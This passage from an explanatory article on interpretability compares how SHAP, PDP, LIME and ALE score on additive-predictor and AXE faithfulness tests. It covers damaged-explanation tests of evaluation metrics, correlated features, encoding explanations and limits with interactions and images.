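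The full study applied random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines to 13 real datasets and nine artificial designs. The table gives the average R² on the real datasets. For the last column, Selbæk and Hammer kept the values on each curve but randomly assigned them to the wrong feature values.

| Method | Only the level fitted | One weight fitted per curve | Curves shuffled |
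|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

Shuffling made every method's score much worse, so the score depends on what the curves contain. LIME scored low partly because the linear models it fits have coefficients that are too small. Fitted weights correct much of this.

The ranking of SHAP and PDP depended on whether the features were independent. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, as expected from the theorem. On the real datasets, SHAP was better on 12 of 13, by 0.096 on average. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that correlated features hurt PDP because it runs the model on feature combinations that almost never occur, though they did not test this directly. Distribution shift may therefore affect the result through the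 explanations, even if it cannot affect the scoring. Selbæk and Hammer also left out one dataset on which a PDP predictor did far worse than guessing the average, so these figures may understate PDP's disadvantage.

One of the paper's controls uses no explanation method. Its curves are averages of the model's recorded outputs in each bin, with a weight fitted to each curve. This control reached an R² of 0.781. The paper says that it scored lower than every explanation method, but its score was higher than LIME's 0.762 and only 0.042 below SHAP's. This is a reason for caution, because with fitted weights, most of the score can be obtained from the recorded predictions alone.

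### Testing the scores on damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer used the same curves to test other scores. They damaged each explanation by adding random noise to its curves or shuffling them, and recorded how often each score rated the intact version better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The standard deviation of the mild noise was half that of the curve's own values, and that of the strong noise was twice that of the curve's values.

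| Score | Mild noise | Strong noise | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| R² of the induced predictor | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

The complexity and sparseness metrics usually gave the damaged explanation a better score. Both favor attributions concentrated on a few features, and noise often inflates one feature by chance. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often list them next to faithfulness metrics, so a reader could easily mistake a better score for a better explanation.

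Infidelity performed well under strong noise but usually scored shuffled curves better than intact ones. According to Selbæk and Hammer, this is because infidelity mostly tests the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves. Their settings may also have contributed, because they computed infidelity with small random changes to the input. Yeh and colleagues had shown that plain gradients are the best explanation of very small changes, and the curves give contributions rather than gradients.

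The new score did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and the small gap was not statistically significant. Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their score is better. They also note that a test that damages curves may favor a score computed from curves.

A more serious limit is that the test only damaged explanations at random. Max-sensitivity passed because noise makes an explanation change erratically as the input changes, but it would give a perfect score to a method that returned the same explanation for every input. B is not a noisy version of A, so a score could pass this test and still fail to tell a correct explanation from one that consistently credits the wrong feature.

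### Features that predict an output without causing it

A feature that the model ignores can still help recover its predictions, because recovering predictions tests association. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used the health records of 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of Shapley values correctly gave body mass index no credit. Another version, which fills in absent features according to their correlations with the known ones, gave it some credit because it is related to features the model uses.

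AXE behaves like the second version. People with a similar body mass index tend to have similar waist sizes, so their recorded predictions also tend to be similar. To show how large this effect can be, the table gives AXE scores for explanations of the small model with n = 1, when every patient receives the same attribution and x1 and x2 are independent and equally often 0 or 1.

| High-risk cut-off | Blood glucose, x3 | Score for A (correct) | Score for B (wrong) |
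|---|---|---|---|
| f of at least 2 | Unrelated to x1 and x2 | 100% | 50% |
| f of at least 2 | Always equal to x1 | 100% | 100% |
| f of at least 1 | 1 exactly when x1 or x2 is 1 | 75% | 100% |

In the last row, the model classifies a patient as high-risk if either x1 or x2 is 1. Knowing x1 is enough to predict the output for half the patients, but for the other half both outputs are equally likely. Glucose happens to match the output for every patient, so the explanation that attributes the output to glucose scores highest, although the model never uses glucose.

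Additive predictors have the same problem. If x1 and x3 are always equal, the curves from A and B both reproduce the small model exactly and get an R² of 1.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither kind of credit is right in general. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the Shapley values that followed correlations identified more of the 40, so a biologist would want those values. For a refused loan applicant, they recommend attributions that credit only the features the model uses. In their experiment on loan data, replacing applicants' top-ranked features with average values lowered predicted risk much faster when these attributions set the ranking. For the model they used, each such attribution equals the change in raw score caused by replacing that feature, so this result was almost guaranteed. But the recommendation does not depend on the experiment,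 since changing a feature that the model ignores does not change the applicant's predicted risk.

An auditor looking for discrimination might want both. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not race, AXE could still give a good score to an explanation that names race. The explanation would be wrong about the model's inputs, but it would alert the auditor that postcode may be a proxy for race.

### Answers hidden in the choice of features

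An explanation's choice of features can also reveal the output, as L2X's choice of single pixels did. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding if knowing which features it chose gives information about the answer beyond what their values provide.

In the simplest example, an explanation picks a patient's height whenever the full record points to pneumonia, and hair colour whenever it points to a cold. A predictor trained on these choices could diagnose every patient from which feature was picked. AXE is less vulnerable to this because it compares a patient whose height was picked with everyone of similar height, including those for whom the explanation picked hair colour.

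A subtler encoding can still score well. Puli and colleagues consider three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 at random. The answer usually equals a if c is 1, and b if c is 0. An encoding explanation names a or b, whichever applies, and never mentions c. They prove that ROAR gives this explanation its best possible score, and that EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on randomly hidden features, scores it above an explanation that always names c. Their own score, STRIPE-X, ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

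They did not analyse AXE, but the example also applies to it. Suppose a model follows the rule without exceptions, and AXE uses one feature and many neighbours.

| Feature named | AXE score |
|---|---|
| a or b, whichever applies | 100% |
| Always a | 75% |
| Always c | 50% |

When a applies, three-quarters of the records with the same value of a have the matching output, so the majority output is always right. A reader would never learn that c matters, although it determines whether a or b applies to each record. Testing larger values of n helps because, with two features, naming c together with a or b still scores 100%, while naming a and b scores 75%.

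Someone could also seek a good score by choosing features based on the prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did this with film reviews, picking words by how strongly they were associated with the predicted label, and EVAL-X failed to detect it. The same method would probably work on AXE, because a record with many columns will usually have at least one column on which most of its neighbours share its output. AXE is therefore safer for comparing existing methods than as a target for designing new ones.

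### Interactions and images

Suppose a model multiplies two features, each −1 or 1 at random. Averaged over the other feature, neither has any effect, so both PDP curves are flat and R² is 0. No other sum of one-feature curves could do better. Selbæk and Hammer therefore report how much of the model's variance the PDP curves can reproduce, so that readers can tell a poor explanation from a model that such curves cannot describe. This share is an upper limit only if the features are independent, and on the real datasets, 48% of the other methods' results exceeded it.

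AXE avoids this problem if n is large enough. Neither feature alone determines the product, but neighbours that match on both always have the same output.

AXE has difficulty with large numbers of features. If records are spread evenly, a neighbourhood that holds 1% of them covers 1% of the range of a single feature. With ten features it has to cover 63% of the range of each, and with 100 features more than 95%, so even the nearest records are hardly near. The top tenth of the pixels in an ordinary photograph would be thousands of features, and the same pixel might show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next.

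AXE and the additive predictors have been demonstrated only on tabular data. For images, a trained network would probably have to replace the nearest neighbours. Jethani and colleagues scored explanations of medical images this way, using a network trained on randomly masked inputs. The explained model still receives no altered inputs, but the score then depends on how well the trained network predicts from incomplete images.
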